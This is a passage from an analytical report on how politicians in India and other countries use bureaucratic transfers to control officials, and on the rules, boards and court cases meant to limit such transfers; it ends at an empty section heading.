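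Khan and colleagues suggest several explanations. Inspectors who had just moved did not yet know their new areas, so they had more trouble finding missing properties. Inspectors who had seen one round of choices may have worked out which areas nobody else wanted. Having to win a good area again a year later may also be discouraging. The researchers conclude that a department should use the rule every few years instead of annually, which would also leave inspectors in place for longer.

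The department also gives up some control over who goes where. This did little harm in Punjab, because the best inspectors tended to choose areas with a larger tax base, where they could collect more. It could do a lot of harm in schools, since the best teachers might all choose the pupils who need them least. Khan and colleagues suggest that a government could limit the choice of posts, for instance by not letting anyone stay in the same place for more than a few years.

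The same rule would be difficult to apply to the IAS, because a District Officer's results can't be reduced to one number. The tax department already collects such a number for its inspectors, but the researchers who wanted to compare IAS officers had to interview 831 people. Ranking officers by such interviews would give them a strong reason to please the raters, some of whom are politicians, and ranking them by one easily measured task might lead them to neglect the others.

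### The democratic case for political control

Voters in an Indian state can remove a Chief Minister, but nobody they elect to the state government can dismiss a District Officer, who may serve until age 60. A party that has promised schools needs officials who will build them. If the Chief Minister also could not choose who runs each district and department, electing a new government might do little to change what the state does.

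Officials can frustrate a politician by working slowly, without openly refusing to do anything. Each member of India's national parliament has a fixed sum to spend on local projects and decides what to build, where and at what cost, but officials must approve the projects. An official who disliked a project, or the member who proposed it, could do a good deal of damage by delaying approval. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (2015), Anusha Nath measures officials' performance by how long this approval takes.

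Protecting officials from transfer also keeps the last government's postings in place. Suppose an outgoing government has filled 50 of a state's 90 important posts with loyalists. If a ban on transfers took effect as the new government came in, all 50 would stay, and the new government would have to carry out its programme through people who want it to fail. The ban would apply equally to all parties, but it would preserve the influence of the one that had most recently abused the power to transfer officials.

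Officials whom politicians cannot control do not necessarily serve the public, which is why Wade did not want simply to shut politicians out of irrigation.

The best evidence for this side comes from India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, then the largest employment programme in the world, which offered paid work to people in the countryside. The areas that officials administered did not always match politicians' constituencies, so some officials answered to one politician and others to several, mostly because of where the boundaries happened to run. Gulzar and Pasquale (2016), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, compared the two groups using data on nearly half a million villages. They also used a regression discontinuity, which compares places just on either side of a dividing line, where other conditions should be similar.

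The scheme ran about 10% better where officials answered to a single politician, according to the summary in Political Science Now's *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*. This suggests that political control is not simply harmful, since we might otherwise expect officials to do worse when one politician is clearly in charge of them.

Gulzar and Pasquale explain this by which politicians benefit. Suppose a politician must put in 6 units of effort to get an official to run the scheme properly, and a well-run scheme brings votes worth 10 units. A politician who gets all the credit gains 4 units overall. If three politicians share the credit equally, each gets about 3.3 units, which is less than the effort required, so none of them will act unless somebody else takes on part of the work. The gap between the two kinds of area was smaller where politicians could claim credit for the improvement,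 which fits this explanation.

The result is about supervision in general, not transfers in particular, since a politician can also influence an official by visiting, complaining to the official's superiors or asking. The result also comes from a programme whose benefits many voters could see. A politician with sole charge of an official who approves building permits might use that position quite differently, because the profits go to a few developers and voters may never find out.

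*Bureaucrats and Politicians* summarises a 2014 study by Daniel Rogger in which autonomous organisations in Nigeria carried out public projects better, on average, than ordinary government agencies. Politicians in closely fought constituencies were also more likely to give projects to these organisations. Perhaps politicians who badly need results sometimes get them by leaving officials alone.

The democratic argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Voters may well have chosen a party because it promised to build roads, so its ministers have a good claim to choose who runs the roads department. But voters did not decide whether a particular farmer owes tax or a particular land sale is legal. Officials who decide such cases are supposed to apply the law the same way whoever is in power, and a minister who moves them for doing so is not carrying out the voters' wishes.

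Many posts involve both kinds of decision. A District Officer carries out the government's development programme and also performs judicial functions. The Chief Minister needs some control over the development work but should have none over the judicial work, and a transfer removes the officer from both. This is a weakness of transfers as a means of democratic control. Ministers can set priorities, budgets and targets without interfering in individual cases, but the threat of a transfer affects everything an official does. That may be one reason poverty fell slightly more slowly in districts with more political transfers, if the transfers were the cause.

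### Published rules and clear responsibility

If Kamran, the tax inspector in the example above, refuses to lower the bill of a minister's cousin, the minister may be able to get him sent somewhere unpleasant under the department's usual system. Under the new rule, his posting depends on how much tax he and his colleagues have collected, so refusing doesn't hurt his chances of a good posting and may even move him up the ranking. The random draw in Abbink's laboratory and the formula that allocates IAS officers to states give similar protection, because they move people around but nobody can use them to punish a particular person for a particular decision.

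The single politician in Gulzar and Pasquale's study and the Korean headmen did have power over particular officials. As far as we can tell, having to live with the results limited their abuse of it. If a headman insisted on a lazy patroller, his own village would go short of water. A politician who was an official's only supervisor could not blame a colleague for a badly run employment scheme. This protection is weaker than a rule, because a headman could still try to get rid of a patroller who refused him more than his share of water. The patroller would then depend on the other headmen and the inspectors.

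Chief Ministers with open discretion over postings have less need to explain a transfer or answer for it. They can order one for "administrative reasons" without saying what those are. They do answer to voters, but voters judge everything the state government does, and few will change their vote because one honest officer was transferred to the archives.

A published rule can prevent someone from misusing postings without giving officials any reason to do their jobs well. The Indian canal patrollers had rules on how often they moved and where they could not serve, but they still had little reason to look after the farmers. The Pakistani rule both prevented misuse and gave officials a reason to do their jobs well, but only because the department had a reasonable measure of what it wanted.

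Rules also tend to restrict one decision and leave the next one open. The allocation formula stops Chief Ministers from choosing which officers join their state's service, but they can decide where each officer works afterwards. In Pakistan, anyone who wanted to favour an inspector would have had to influence the revenue figures, the make-up of the groups or the list of available areas. The researchers closed off some of these routes by forming the groups at random and drawing the lots in public. In an earlier study, they had also checked the department's revenue figures against bank records and found no significant discrepancy. A department that ran the scheme on its own would need somebody else to do this.

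Publishing a timetable for transfers can help people who want to bribe officials. A contractor who knows that an engineer will stay for three more years can judge how long a bribe will remain useful. Rotation may work partly because people do not know who will hold the office next. A government can keep that uncertainty without leaving the choice to a minister if it publishes the rule and draws the names by lot.

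## Do leaders outside India use transfers in the same way?

IAS officers are very hard to dismiss, so transfers might matter in India in a way they do not elsewhere. Researchers have looked for similar patterns among local officials in Ghana, security officers in Kenya and judges in Japan. In the United States, a government watchdog examined a wave of transfers in one department. The four countries differ in who decides the postings and what that person wants from the officials.

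### Contracts and campaign money in Ghana

Ghana's President appoints each district's chief executive, who chairs the board that awards contracts for local infrastructure. Career civil servants help run the process and are supposed to follow a 2003 procurement law. The International Growth Centre's *Local government corruption in Ghana* explains that politicians cannot fire these officials, which makes transfers important, as in India.

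Brierley (2018), in *Procurement mismanagement and the politicisation of bureaucratic transfers in Ghana*, found that many officials feared being transferred if they insisted on fair competition for contracts. One told her that the chief executive would go to the regional minister to arrange the transfer. The next district would then hear that the newcomer was not a team player, and an officer who moves often is "tagged as a bad officer". An official who insists on fair competition once may therefore suffer for it in several postings.

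In 2015 and 2016, Brierley surveyed 864 officials in 80 randomly selected local governments to find out whether officials were helping the governing party fund its campaigns from public contracts. She asked whether contracts in their district went to contractors likely to give part of the money to the party's election campaign.

Few officials would admit this openly, so each rolled a die to determine whether to answer honestly or give a set answer. Nobody could tell from a "yes" whether an official had admitted anything.

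| Chief executive's influence over transfers, in the official's view | Officials | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 34.3% |
| Not a lot | 38 | 36.8% |
| Some | 217 | 48.4% |
| A lot | 472 | 49.8% |

These seem to be raw answers, including those dictated by the die. If so, the real difference between the groups is larger than the table shows. If a one meant "say no", a six meant "say yes", and the other four numbers meant "tell the truth", a sixth of each group would have said yes because of the die. Among officials answering honestly, the share saying yes would then be about 26% in the first group and 50% in the last.

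The difference is also uncertain, because only 70 officials thought their chief executive had no influence. Even if every answer were independent, the 15-point gap in the table could be anything from about 3 to 28 points. A more serious problem is that the same officials reported both the corruption and the chief executive's power over transfers, so an official who disliked the chief executive might have exaggerated both.

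Brierley (2020), in *Unprincipled principals*, combined a list experiment with a survey and interviews. In a list experiment, some people see a list of harmless statements and others see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Everyone says only how many statements are true, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows how common the sensitive one is. Brierley concluded that politicians get officials to cooperate in corruption by threatening to transfer those who refuse. This is more direct evidence of threats than career records can provide.

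Other answers resemble the Indian findings. Almost eight in ten officials said they could be transferred at any time, and six in ten said transfers were more likely after an election. As with India's land officials, the politicians can profit even if the official takes nothing. Brierley notes that these civil servants have few chances to collect bribes of their own, since they do not sell licences or medicines to the public.

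The threat can fail if officials can appeal. In early 2017 a Ghanaian police officer tried to close an unlicensed broadcasting company. According to the International Growth Centre, the company had donated to a well-known member of parliament, who tried to have the officer moved to a remote area. The officer hired a lawyer, who persuaded the President's advisory board to revoke the transfer.

### Loyal officers and Kenyan elections

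In the 1990s, Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi ran an autocracy that had to win elections. Internal security officers could help him by coercing people, but they could also quietly do less than he wanted. Hassan (2017), in *The Strategic Shuffle*, studied how such a president might deal with this problem by choosing where each officer served.

She argues that the president considers how much an area matters to the election and how loyal each officer is likely to be. Loyalty depends on what the officer stands to gain if the president wins. Officers from the president's own ethnic group generally had the most to gain.

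The match between officer and area matters. Suppose full cooperation is worth 10 units to the president in one district and 2 in another. A loyal officer will cooperate fully, and a second officer will do half of what the president wants. If the loyal officer goes to the more important district, the president gets 10 units there and 1 in the other, for a total of 11. If the officers swap places, the total is only 7. The president gains 4 units by posting the same two people differently, without threatening either of them.

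Hassan tested the argument with data on 8,000 local security appointments and found that postings followed loyalty and electoral importance. In Iyer and Mani's evidence on District Officers, new Chief Ministers also seem to have put reliable people where they needed them most.

Neither study can observe loyalty directly. Hassan uses ethnicity as a proxy for it, much as Iyer and Mani use caste in Uttar Pradesh, but some officers from the president's ethnic group may have had little to gain from his victory. And appointment records show where officers went but not what anyone told them to do there.

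### What happened to Japanese judges after sensitive rulings

Japanese judges usually join the judiciary in their twenties and stay until they are 65. They serve ten-year terms, which are nearly always renewed, and the constitution forbids cutting their pay. But they move roughly every three years, and a personnel office in the Supreme Court's General Secretariat decides where they go. Career judges run the Secretariat, under the supervision of the Supreme Court.

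Politicians can influence these decisions only indirectly, through the cabinet, which appoints the Supreme Court's justices. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) controlled the cabinet from 1955 to 1993. In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) asked whether judges who ruled against the party's interests got worse postings afterwards.

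Judges generally want to work in Tokyo and consider administrative duties prestigious, while a posting to a branch office is embarrassing. The researchers measured how much of the following decade each judge spent in prestigious posts and in branch offices. They controlled for the judge's postings over the previous decade, seniority, university, failed attempts at the entrance examination and number of published opinions, so a judge whose career had always been poor would not count as evidence of punishment.

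| Ruling against the party's interests | Judges studied | Judges who ruled this way | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's military or the American bases are unconstitutional | 47 | 5 | Less time in prestigious posts |
| Electoral districts that favour rural voters are invalid (before the mid-1980s) | 89 | 7 | More time in branch offices |
| The national government must stop an action while a case continues | 130 | 42 | Less time in prestigious posts |

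The electoral cases are the most interesting test because the party's interests changed. The LDP had long relied on rural voters, whose votes counted for more than city dwellers' votes. By the mid-1980s its leaders were turning it into an urban party and no longer needed the old districts. Judges who struck down the districts before this shift spent more time in branch offices, but judges who did so later suffered no detectable penalty.

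Judges who issued injunctions against local governments, many of which the LDP no longer controlled, did not get worse postings. If the Secretariat had just disliked judges who interfered with elected governments, one would expect it to have punished these judges too.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. Ramseyer and Rasmusen used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. The electoral result would still be significant under the more common two-tailed test, but it depends on only seven judges. The other two results would narrowly miss significance.

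The researchers also studied about 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968, of whom 140 belonged to the left-wing Young Jurists League. League members took almost a year longer to reach their first post with personnel responsibilities, a step that some observers take as a sign of a judge's pay grade. The average time to reach such a post was about 22 years. The difference was also not statistically significant when the researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long delays.

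### Who is behind the personnel office?

The legal scholar John Haley accepts that some judges suffered for their views but thinks that Ramseyer and Rasmusen blame the wrong people. In *The Japanese Judiciary*, Haley (2003) argues that senior judges control their juniors' careers to protect the courts from politicians. He points out that the research found no case of a politician intervening in any appointment, posting or promotion over 30 years.

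Ramseyer and Rasmusen's explanation does not require the LDP to intervene. As Haley describes it, they believe senior judges knew what the party wanted without being told. Haley objects that such a theory is almost impossible to disprove. Weingast and Moran's argument about the United States Congress has the same problem.

Haley also objects that the LDP, the senior judges and most Japanese voters often wanted the same thing. Voters may have disliked rulings against the military as much as the party did. Judges who made such rulings also tended to defy the Supreme Court's precedents, and a personnel office might penalise that for professional reasons. The electoral cases do not show whether the motive was political or professional, because the Supreme Court changed its position on rural districts along with the party's leaders.

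Individual judges' careers suggest that any punishment was limited. The three judges who ruled in 1973 that Japan's armed forces were unconstitutional all stayed on the bench for more than fifteen years afterwards. Haley considers the later postings of two of them average or better, and calculates that no more than 50 of the 140 League members did worse than the average judge.

But Haley describes a real purge. By 1971 about 230 younger judges had joined the League, and senior judges feared its influence. That year, without giving a reason, they left one member, Yasuaki Miyamoto, off the list of judges for reappointment. Other members stopped advancing, and some resigned after being sent to remote and less important courts. According to Haley, only one other judge had ever been refused reappointment, for declining a routine transfer for family reasons.

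Tokiyasu Fujita, who served on the Supreme Court for seven and a half years, largely agrees with Haley. In *The Supreme Court of Japan*, Fujita (2011) concedes that the courts once overreacted to left-leaning movements, but doubts that a judge's politics now matter much unless they are extreme. But he never worked in the Secretariat, and he calls his account of how it handles personnel conjecture.

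Later research has weakened the finding about the League. Ramseyer and Rasmusen left out 164 judges who had quit or died fairly early without reaching the post in question, and treated another 83, who left later, as if they had reached it on the day they left. They argued that these adjustments made discrimination harder to find. Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015), in *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, corrected the data and used a method designed to account for judges who leave before reaching the post. They found no discrimination against left-wing judges in the timing of promotion. Their reanalysis concerns League membership, so it does not overturn the results about particular rulings.

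The LDP's loss of power in 1993 offered a way to test whether politicians were behind the postings. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found in a later paper that the way the courts managed judges' careers changed little. This fits Haley's explanation, but the test is not decisive, because the party was soon back in government and its Supreme Court appointees did not leave when it lost office.

Both sides therefore agree that judges could be disciplined through their postings without being dismissed. They disagree about whether the people who decided the postings were acting for the LDP or applying their own idea of a good judge.

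Haley reports that judicial corruption is practically unheard of in Japan, and he thinks regular moves and close supervision by other judges help explain this. He describes South Korea as the only other country that has a central personnel office for judges and regularly moves them around the country.

### The Interior Department's reassignments

Senior career managers in the American federal government belong to the Senior Executive Service. They are supposed to provide continuity when a new President brings in political appointees. But an agency can transfer them, or "reassign" them in American usage, to any other senior executive post they are qualified for within the agency.

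By law, an agency must give 15 days' written notice of a reassignment. For a move beyond commuting distance, it must first consult the executive and then give 60 days' notice with written reasons. It generally cannot reassign anyone against their will in the first 120 days after a new agency head takes over. This waiting period happens to nearly match the first four months under a new Chief Minister, when Iyer and Mani found most of the extra transfers.

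At the Interior Department, the waiting period did little more than delay the moves. Ryan Zinke became Secretary of the Interior on 1 March 2017. The department sent most of the notices on day 106 of his tenure, and the first reassignment took effect on day 123. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined how the department handled the moves in *Reassignment of Senior Executives at the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2018).

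A board of six political appointees chose 35 career executives to transfer, 34 of them at its first meeting. Of the department's roughly 227 senior executives, 27 moved. Three others resigned, two stayed in their posts until they retired, and the board cancelled the remaining three transfers.

Board members gave the inspectors three reasons for the reassignments: some executives had been in their posts too long, some should move out of Washington, and some should share their knowledge with other parts of the department. The choices fitted these reasons poorly. Of the 35 executives, 26 had been in their posts for less than five years, and one for less than eight months. The board proposed moving four people from Washington to field offices, but also four from field offices to Washington. For 18 of the executives, the only reason that applied was a move to a different kind of work, and for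 another four, none of the reasons applied.

The board kept no minutes or record of votes, only photographs of poster boards. No member could say who had ordered the reassignments. One said the board had discussed only the executives its members knew and had given little thought to the rest. To learn about the executives' qualifications, the board relied on short biographies the executives had written for another purpose.

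Joel Clement, who had directed the department's Office of Policy Analysis, was among those moved, according to Inside Climate News' *Investigators* (2018). He filed a whistleblower complaint and publicly accused the administration of retaliating against him for speaking out about climate change. CNN (2018) reported that Democrats feared the department was trying to silence executives or make them resign.

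Many of the executives had similar suspicions. The inspectors interviewed 31 of the 35, and 17 of them wondered whether the moves were political or punitive, or were related to a past conflict or their approaching retirement. Twelve thought the reason might be their earlier work, including work on climate change, energy or conservation. But eight viewed their reassignment positively.

The Deputy Secretary, David Bernhardt, replied that the moves were lawful and that reassigning executives was a good way to develop them and bring new perspectives to the department. In 2015 President Obama had already set a goal of rotating 15% of senior executives across the government in 2017, including temporary moves. The Interior Department had reassigned between 3.9% and 12.8% of its executives each year from 2009 to 2017, and the 27 moves amounted to about 12%. Bernhardt added that the guidelines the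 board had ignored were only recommendations, and that the department had not followed them under previous leaders.

The department had documented so little that the inspectors could not tell whether it had met the legal requirements for the reassignments. They also did not conclude that the reassignments were political. The evidence fits a careless attempt at rotation about as well as it fits a purge. If the moves were haphazard, they would have been a poor threat, because executives could not have avoided them by cooperating more. Executives who suspected retaliation may still have become more cautious, but the inspectors did not study whether anyone's decisions changed.

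### How much depends on the ban on dismissal?

India's protection against dismissal helps to explain why politicians there rely so much on transfers, but transfers do not get their power from it. Suppose an official values their current post 10 units more than a job in the archives, and the archives job 30 units more than unemployment. A politician who can only transfer the official can enforce any demand that burdens the official by less than 10 units. If the politician can also dismiss the official, that limit rises to 40. Protection against dismissal therefore reduces how much a politician can demand, and leaves transfers as one of the strongest threats available.

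Secure jobs and political transfers may go together for a reason. In *The Co-opted State*, Brierley (2026) argues that politicians in young democracies want competent officials to carry out their policies but worry that such officials will be less loyal. To solve this problem, they hire on merit and keep control over officials' careers afterwards. India, one of the book's comparison cases, fits this description well.

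The Kenyan pattern depends least on job security. Even a president who could dismiss any officer at will would have a limited number of loyal ones, and would gain by sending them where they were most useful. At the Interior Department, by contrast, the reassignments may have partly served as a substitute for dismissal, since three executives resigned instead of moving. That result might satisfy someone who wanted to remove a protected official, though nobody has shown that the board intended it.

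In most of these cases, the people who decide postings also rarely have to explain their decisions. Ghanaian officials said that a transfer could come at any time, the Japanese courts gave no reason for dropping Miyamoto, and Indian governments cite "administrative reasons". Under the experimental rule in Pakistan, by contrast, a tax inspector could see from the performance ranking why a colleague had got the better area. American law came closest to requiring an explanation, but only for moves beyond commuting distance. Even then, the Interior Department's own inspectors could not work out why its board had chosen most of the people it moved.

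## Have minimum tenures and Civil Services Boards curbed political transfers?

Since the 1980s, official inquiries and later the Supreme Court have tried to make India's Chief Ministers wait before moving an officer, take advice first and give reasons. Binding rules now impose all three requirements for the IAS. These rules have delayed some transfers, but there is little sign that they have stopped politicians from choosing who gets which post.

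### What the reform commissions proposed

In 1988 the Sarkaria Commission, which reviewed relations between the central government and the states, reported that states used transfers to "discipline" officers and make them more "pliable". It considered but rejected an independent tribunal for such cases, because officers could already complain to the Central Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes over government service. According to Ranganathan, the commission recommended only that the central government dissuade states from such transfers.

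Later inquiries recommended that a board examine premature transfers, meaning those ordered before an officer has served the minimum period for the post. Their recommendations differed on who should sit on the board and what should happen when a government ignored it.

| Proposal | Minimum stay | Members | If the government disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Pay Commission (1997) | 3 to 5 years, or 2 to 3 in posts prone to vested interests | Three | The legislature would receive the papers |
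| Hota Committee (2004) | At least 3 years | The Chief Secretary and senior officers | The Chief Minister would record reasons, and the officer could go to an ombudsman |
| Second Administrative Reforms Commission (2008) | Set by the new body for each post | Five, mostly from outside government | The body's decision on length of tenure would bind the government |

The Fifth Pay Commission's proposal relied on publicity. A government that rejected the board's report would have to lay the whole record before the legislature at its next session and share it with the officer for use in court. A Chief Minister could still order the transfer, but the opposition could ask about it.

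Some states had already set up Civil Services Boards by executive order, with the Chief Secretary in the chair. The Hota Committee found that these boards had mostly "merely formalized the wishes of their Chief Ministers". It proposed keeping the same kind of membership but giving the board a basis in law. Before a premature transfer, a senior officer would hold a quick inquiry. If the officer being transferred still thought the move unjustified, they could appeal to a three-member ombudsman, who could award damages and whose reports would go to the state legislature. The Chief Minister would still make the final decision.

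The Second Commission wanted the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition to jointly recommend the members of the central body, so that the government of the day would not pick them alone. The states would set up similar bodies. The central body would also report to Parliament on how long officers actually stayed in each post. Ranganathan notes that none of the three inquiries explained why it chose the number of years it did.

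### The Supreme Court's ruling

A group of retired civil servants took these reports to the Supreme Court of India and asked it to order independent boards and fixed tenures. *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2013) records that even the petitioners' lawyer accepted that a board should only advise. The central and state governments objected that an independent board would intrude on ministers who answer to the people, and would give officers two lines of control. They added that they already moved officers only after three years, but the exceptions they listed (promotion, the interest of work and administrative reasons) would cover almost any transfer.

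The Court found, as the petitioners had argued, that state governments moved officers frequently "at the whims and fancies of the executive head". But it refused to give outsiders a role in transfers without a law passed by Parliament or a state legislature. It ordered governments to set up boards of serving senior officials within three months, to operate until Parliament legislated. It also ordered them to secure a minimum tenure for civil servants. Politicians could overrule a board if they recorded their reasons.

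The Second Commission had proposed outside members, but the judges attributed the idea to the Hota Committee. The boards the judges ordered were much like those the Hota Committee had called rubber stamps, and had neither the ombudsman nor the reports to the legislature.

The Court also told states to require superiors to put their instructions in writing. This could matter as much as the boards, because an officer who is transferred after refusing an unlawful request has a much stronger case if the request is on file.

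The petitioners had hoped for something closer to the Court's 2006 ruling on the police, *Prakash Singh v. Union of India*. The Court ordered a minimum tenure of two years for officers in key operational posts, from the heads of police stations to the state's police chief. It also ordered each state to set up a Police Establishment Board, made up of the police chief and four other senior officers. The board would decide the transfers of officers up to the rank of deputy superintendent, a power the Court never gave the Civil Services Boards, and recommend postings for more senior officers. A state government could interfere with the board's decisions only in exceptional cases and with recorded reasons.

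### How a board works

The central government put the 2013 ruling into effect through the Department of Personnel and Training's *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Amendment Rules, 2014*. An IAS officer in a cadre post, one reserved for the service, must stay for at least two years. Promotion, retirement, a loan outside the state or training of more than two months can end the posting sooner. According to a government answer in Parliament, 13 state cadres already had a two-year minimum, and the change extended it to every state cadre and to the police and forest services.

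Each state's Civil Services Board has three members: the Chief Secretary, another of the most senior officials, and the head of the personnel department. Under the 2014 rules, a premature transfer involved these steps:

1. The board asked the department concerned for a detailed justification.
2. It obtained the officer's comments.
3. It recommended the transfer only if the reasons satisfied it.
4. The government accepted the recommendation or rejected it, recording its reasons.
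5. Every three months, the board sent the central government the names of the officers it had recommended for early transfer, with the reasons.

Two years later the department relaxed this procedure in the *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Second Amendment Rules, 2016*. The board now "may" obtain information about a proposed transfer, and it no longer has to hear the officer. An annual return replaced the quarterly report. It gives the dates of the board's meetings, the number of officers transferred, their tenures and whether the state followed the rules, but the state no longer has to explain individual transfers. The state must publish the return online, which is an improvement, although the return contains only the state's own account of its compliance.

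The board's advice does not bind the government, which can now amend a recommendation as well as reject it. The Chief Minister has to record the reasons on file, but the rules do not define a good reason or require the government to publish its reasons or show them to the officer.

### A timetable for irrigation engineers in West Bengal

A state can restrict transfers more tightly by fixing in advance who is due to move. West Bengal's irrigation department, which had no specific transfer rules, did this in September 2014 with its *Policy for Posting & Transfer of Engineer Officers* (2014). Under the policy, senior engineers become liable to transfer after three years in one place and junior engineers after four.

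Each year a committee of chief engineers reviews a database of past postings. By October it lists the senior engineers due to move and proposes a new place for each. The department's top official takes the list to the minister for approval, the orders go out by November, and everyone moves by the end of December. Junior engineers can name three preferred places. The policy shares out the less popular postings by sending new recruits to two groups of outlying districts and requiring every engineer to serve at least two tenures there.

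On the canals that Wade studied, a minister could sell a post or remove an engineer at any time. Under this timetable, an engineer who refused a contractor a favour would know that any transfer was supposed to wait for the regular round, and that a committee would propose the new post. But the minister still approves the list, and one clause lets the government make exceptions "on administrative grounds without giving reasons". This makes the policy weaker than the IAS rules, which require a written explanation. The policy would protect engineers mainly when the minister wanted to follow it.

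### The case against Kerala

The fullest record of how a state has treated the IAS rules comes from Kerala, where the IAS officers' association went to the Central Administrative Tribunal in 2023. According to the tribunal's interim order, *Kerala IAS Officers Association Versus Union of India* (2023), the association said that Kerala's board had met once or twice in 2014 and 2015 and never again. It also said that seven people had been posted as head of the department for Scheduled Castes development in six months, and that the average tenure of IAS officers had fallen well below a year. These were the association's claims, not the tribunal's findings, but the state disputed its duty to consult the board more than it disputed the transfers.

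In November 2023 the tribunal ordered Kerala to stop filling cadre posts without the board's recommendation where the rules required one. The state challenged the order in the High Court. Indian Mandarins (2024) reports that four top officials signed the challenge, including the Chief Secretary, who chairs the board that the order required the state to consult.

The dispute then centred on B. Ashok, who ran the agriculture department and led the association. The government tried repeatedly to move him:

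| Date | Where the government sent Ashok | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A commission on local government reform | The tribunal kept him in agriculture and cancelled the order in June |
| August 2025 | A state-owned transport finance company | The tribunal suspended the order |
| September 2025 | The personnel department | The tribunal put the order on hold |
| March 2026 | The department for soldiers' welfare | The transfer went ahead |

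The government issued the September order the day before a hearing, while the previous order was still suspended. In its final ruling, *M G Rajamanickam Ias Kerala Ias Officers ... vs Department Of Personnel* (2026), the tribunal said that this could have the effect of bypassing its own order.

Much of the case concerned the meaning of "appointment". The rules call for the board's recommendation on "all appointments of cadre officers". Kerala argued that this meant an officer's first entry into the cadre, so the board had no part in later moves unless they were premature. Ashok had been in his post for more than two years by August 2025, so on the state's reading the government could transfer him without consulting the board.

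The tribunal rejected this on 6 March 2026. It required the state to consult the board whether or not an officer had completed the minimum tenure, as Kerala Kaumudi's *Setback for government* (2026) reports. It also cancelled Ashok's transfers, none of which had gone through the board, according to Onmanorama's *CAT wants minimum tenure for IAS officers, cancels multiple government orders* (2026).

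By 13 March, a week after Ashok's victory, the government had moved him to soldiers' welfare on the recommendation of a board headed by the Chief Secretary. Kerala Kaumudi's *Tension between Government and IAS officers over recent transfers* (2026) describes the new post as less important. He had spent three and a half years in agriculture, so an ordinary rotation might have moved him too. After three attempts to transfer him in 14 months, though, it is hard to believe that the board decided independently.

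The government suspended him for criticising it in the media without permission, shortly before the results of that spring's state election. The opposition won, and in June the new government lifted the suspension, according to IANS's *Kerala* (2026). Manorama News (2026) reports that the new government then put him in charge of higher education. The courts had kept him in the agriculture post for over a year, but a change of government restored his career.

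According to press accounts, the new government also transfers officers it disagrees with. In November 2026 it transferred four senior IAS officers. The newspaper Madhyamam (2026) attributes the transfers to differences with the government and infighting in a department.

### How much courts will do

Kerala's officers could rely on a legally binding rule. Officials without one can expect less help from the courts, because India's Supreme Court has repeatedly held that government employees have no right to a particular post. Judges will normally cancel a transfer only if it breaks a binding rule, comes from someone without the authority to order it, or is made in bad faith, which is hard to prove. A transfer at a legislator's request is not automatically unlawful, since legislators are supposed to pass on complaints from the public.

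Even in Kerala, legal challenges to transfers have had mixed results. In June 2026 a tribunal stayed the transfer of 181 land and revenue officials (Kerala Kaumudi, *Mass transfer of 181 revenue officials*, 2026). That month the High Court overturned an order that had let the state's director of health services stay on despite a transfer (Jennath, *Kerala High Court Sets Aside KAT Order*, 2026).

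Judges can uncover political involvement in a transfer when they see the government's file, as a case from Karnataka shows. In November 2019 the state government posted an engineer, Prem Singh, to a senior public works job in the city of Kalaburagi and moved out the incumbent, Prakash Srihari. On the same day it put Singh's posting on hold without giving a reason. According to the Karnataka High Court's judgment in *Sri. Prem Singh S/O Bhikku Singh vs The State Of Karnataka* (2020), the judges found in the records that legislators had written in support of Srihari and a minister in support of Singh.

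Karnataka's transfer guidelines, which have legal force, prohibit officials from using political pressure to get a post and bar anyone who does so from that post. The court therefore barred both men from the job. This went further than cancelling one bad order, because it made political backing a disadvantage. But the court could do this only because the politicians had made their requests in writing, whereas a telephone call would have left no record for the judges to find.

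The case also suggests that officials can benefit from political influence, not only suffer from it. Srihari had worked in Kalaburagi for almost ten years, and both men had politicians backing them. A minimum tenure can protect a well-connected officer from a rival as well as an honest one from a minister.

### What has happened in other states

There is no good national measure of compliance. Ranganathan, citing a 2015 press report, says several states had not set up boards despite the Court's order. Mehta wrote in July 2025 that many states still had no working board, but did not name them. In Punjab, members of the governing party protested when the state set up its board in 2020. They complained that officers appointed under the previous government did not show them due respect, and they saw the board as reducing their influence.

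Large reshuffles have continued. Mehta reports that in June 2025 Rajasthan moved 62 IAS officers, including 11 District Officers, and Tamil Nadu moved 55. Telangana's municipal administration department had four commissioners in one year, one of whom lasted a month. Some of these officers may have completed two years, so the totals do not show how many transfers broke the rule, but a one-month posting clearly defeats the rule's purpose.

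The average tenure of 1.3 years that Mehta cites for Uttar Pradesh is about the same as Iyer and Mani's average for the whole country before the two-year rule. This comparison shows no sign of improvement in Uttar Pradesh, but it does not prove that nothing has changed, because the two figures cover different posts and places.

Mehta's figure of 2.7 years for Kerala is hard to reconcile with what the officers' association told the tribunal, though the association counted a wider range of posts and was trying to win a case. Mehta also praised Kerala as a rare state where checks on transfers had begun to work, but Ashok's experience over the following months does not support that judgement.

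The two-year minimum tenure may have had an effect that press reports of reshuffles do not capture, such as making governments wait a few months longer before moving an officer. Thirteen cadres had the minimum before 2014 and the rest did not, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing how tenures changed in the two groups when the rule became general.

### A trial that froze police transfers

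The police in Rajasthan worked with researchers, including the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, to test whether longer postings would improve services if they were actually enforced. They assigned reforms at random among 162 police stations. Some stations stopped transferring staff, some trained them, some gave them a weekly day off and rotated their duties, and some let local people observe their work. The researchers then surveyed the public and victims of crime, and sent people to stations to try to report invented crimes.

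*Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?*, a 2012 working paper, reported that both the transfer freeze and the training improved police work and victims' satisfaction. The version published in 2021, *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, found robust effects only from the training and from the decoy visits, which gave officers a reason to treat every complaint seriously.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that stability alone makes officials perform better. Police leaders had agreed to the freeze, so the trial also doesn't show whether a Civil Services Board would resist a Chief Minister who wanted an official moved.

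### How governments get around the rules

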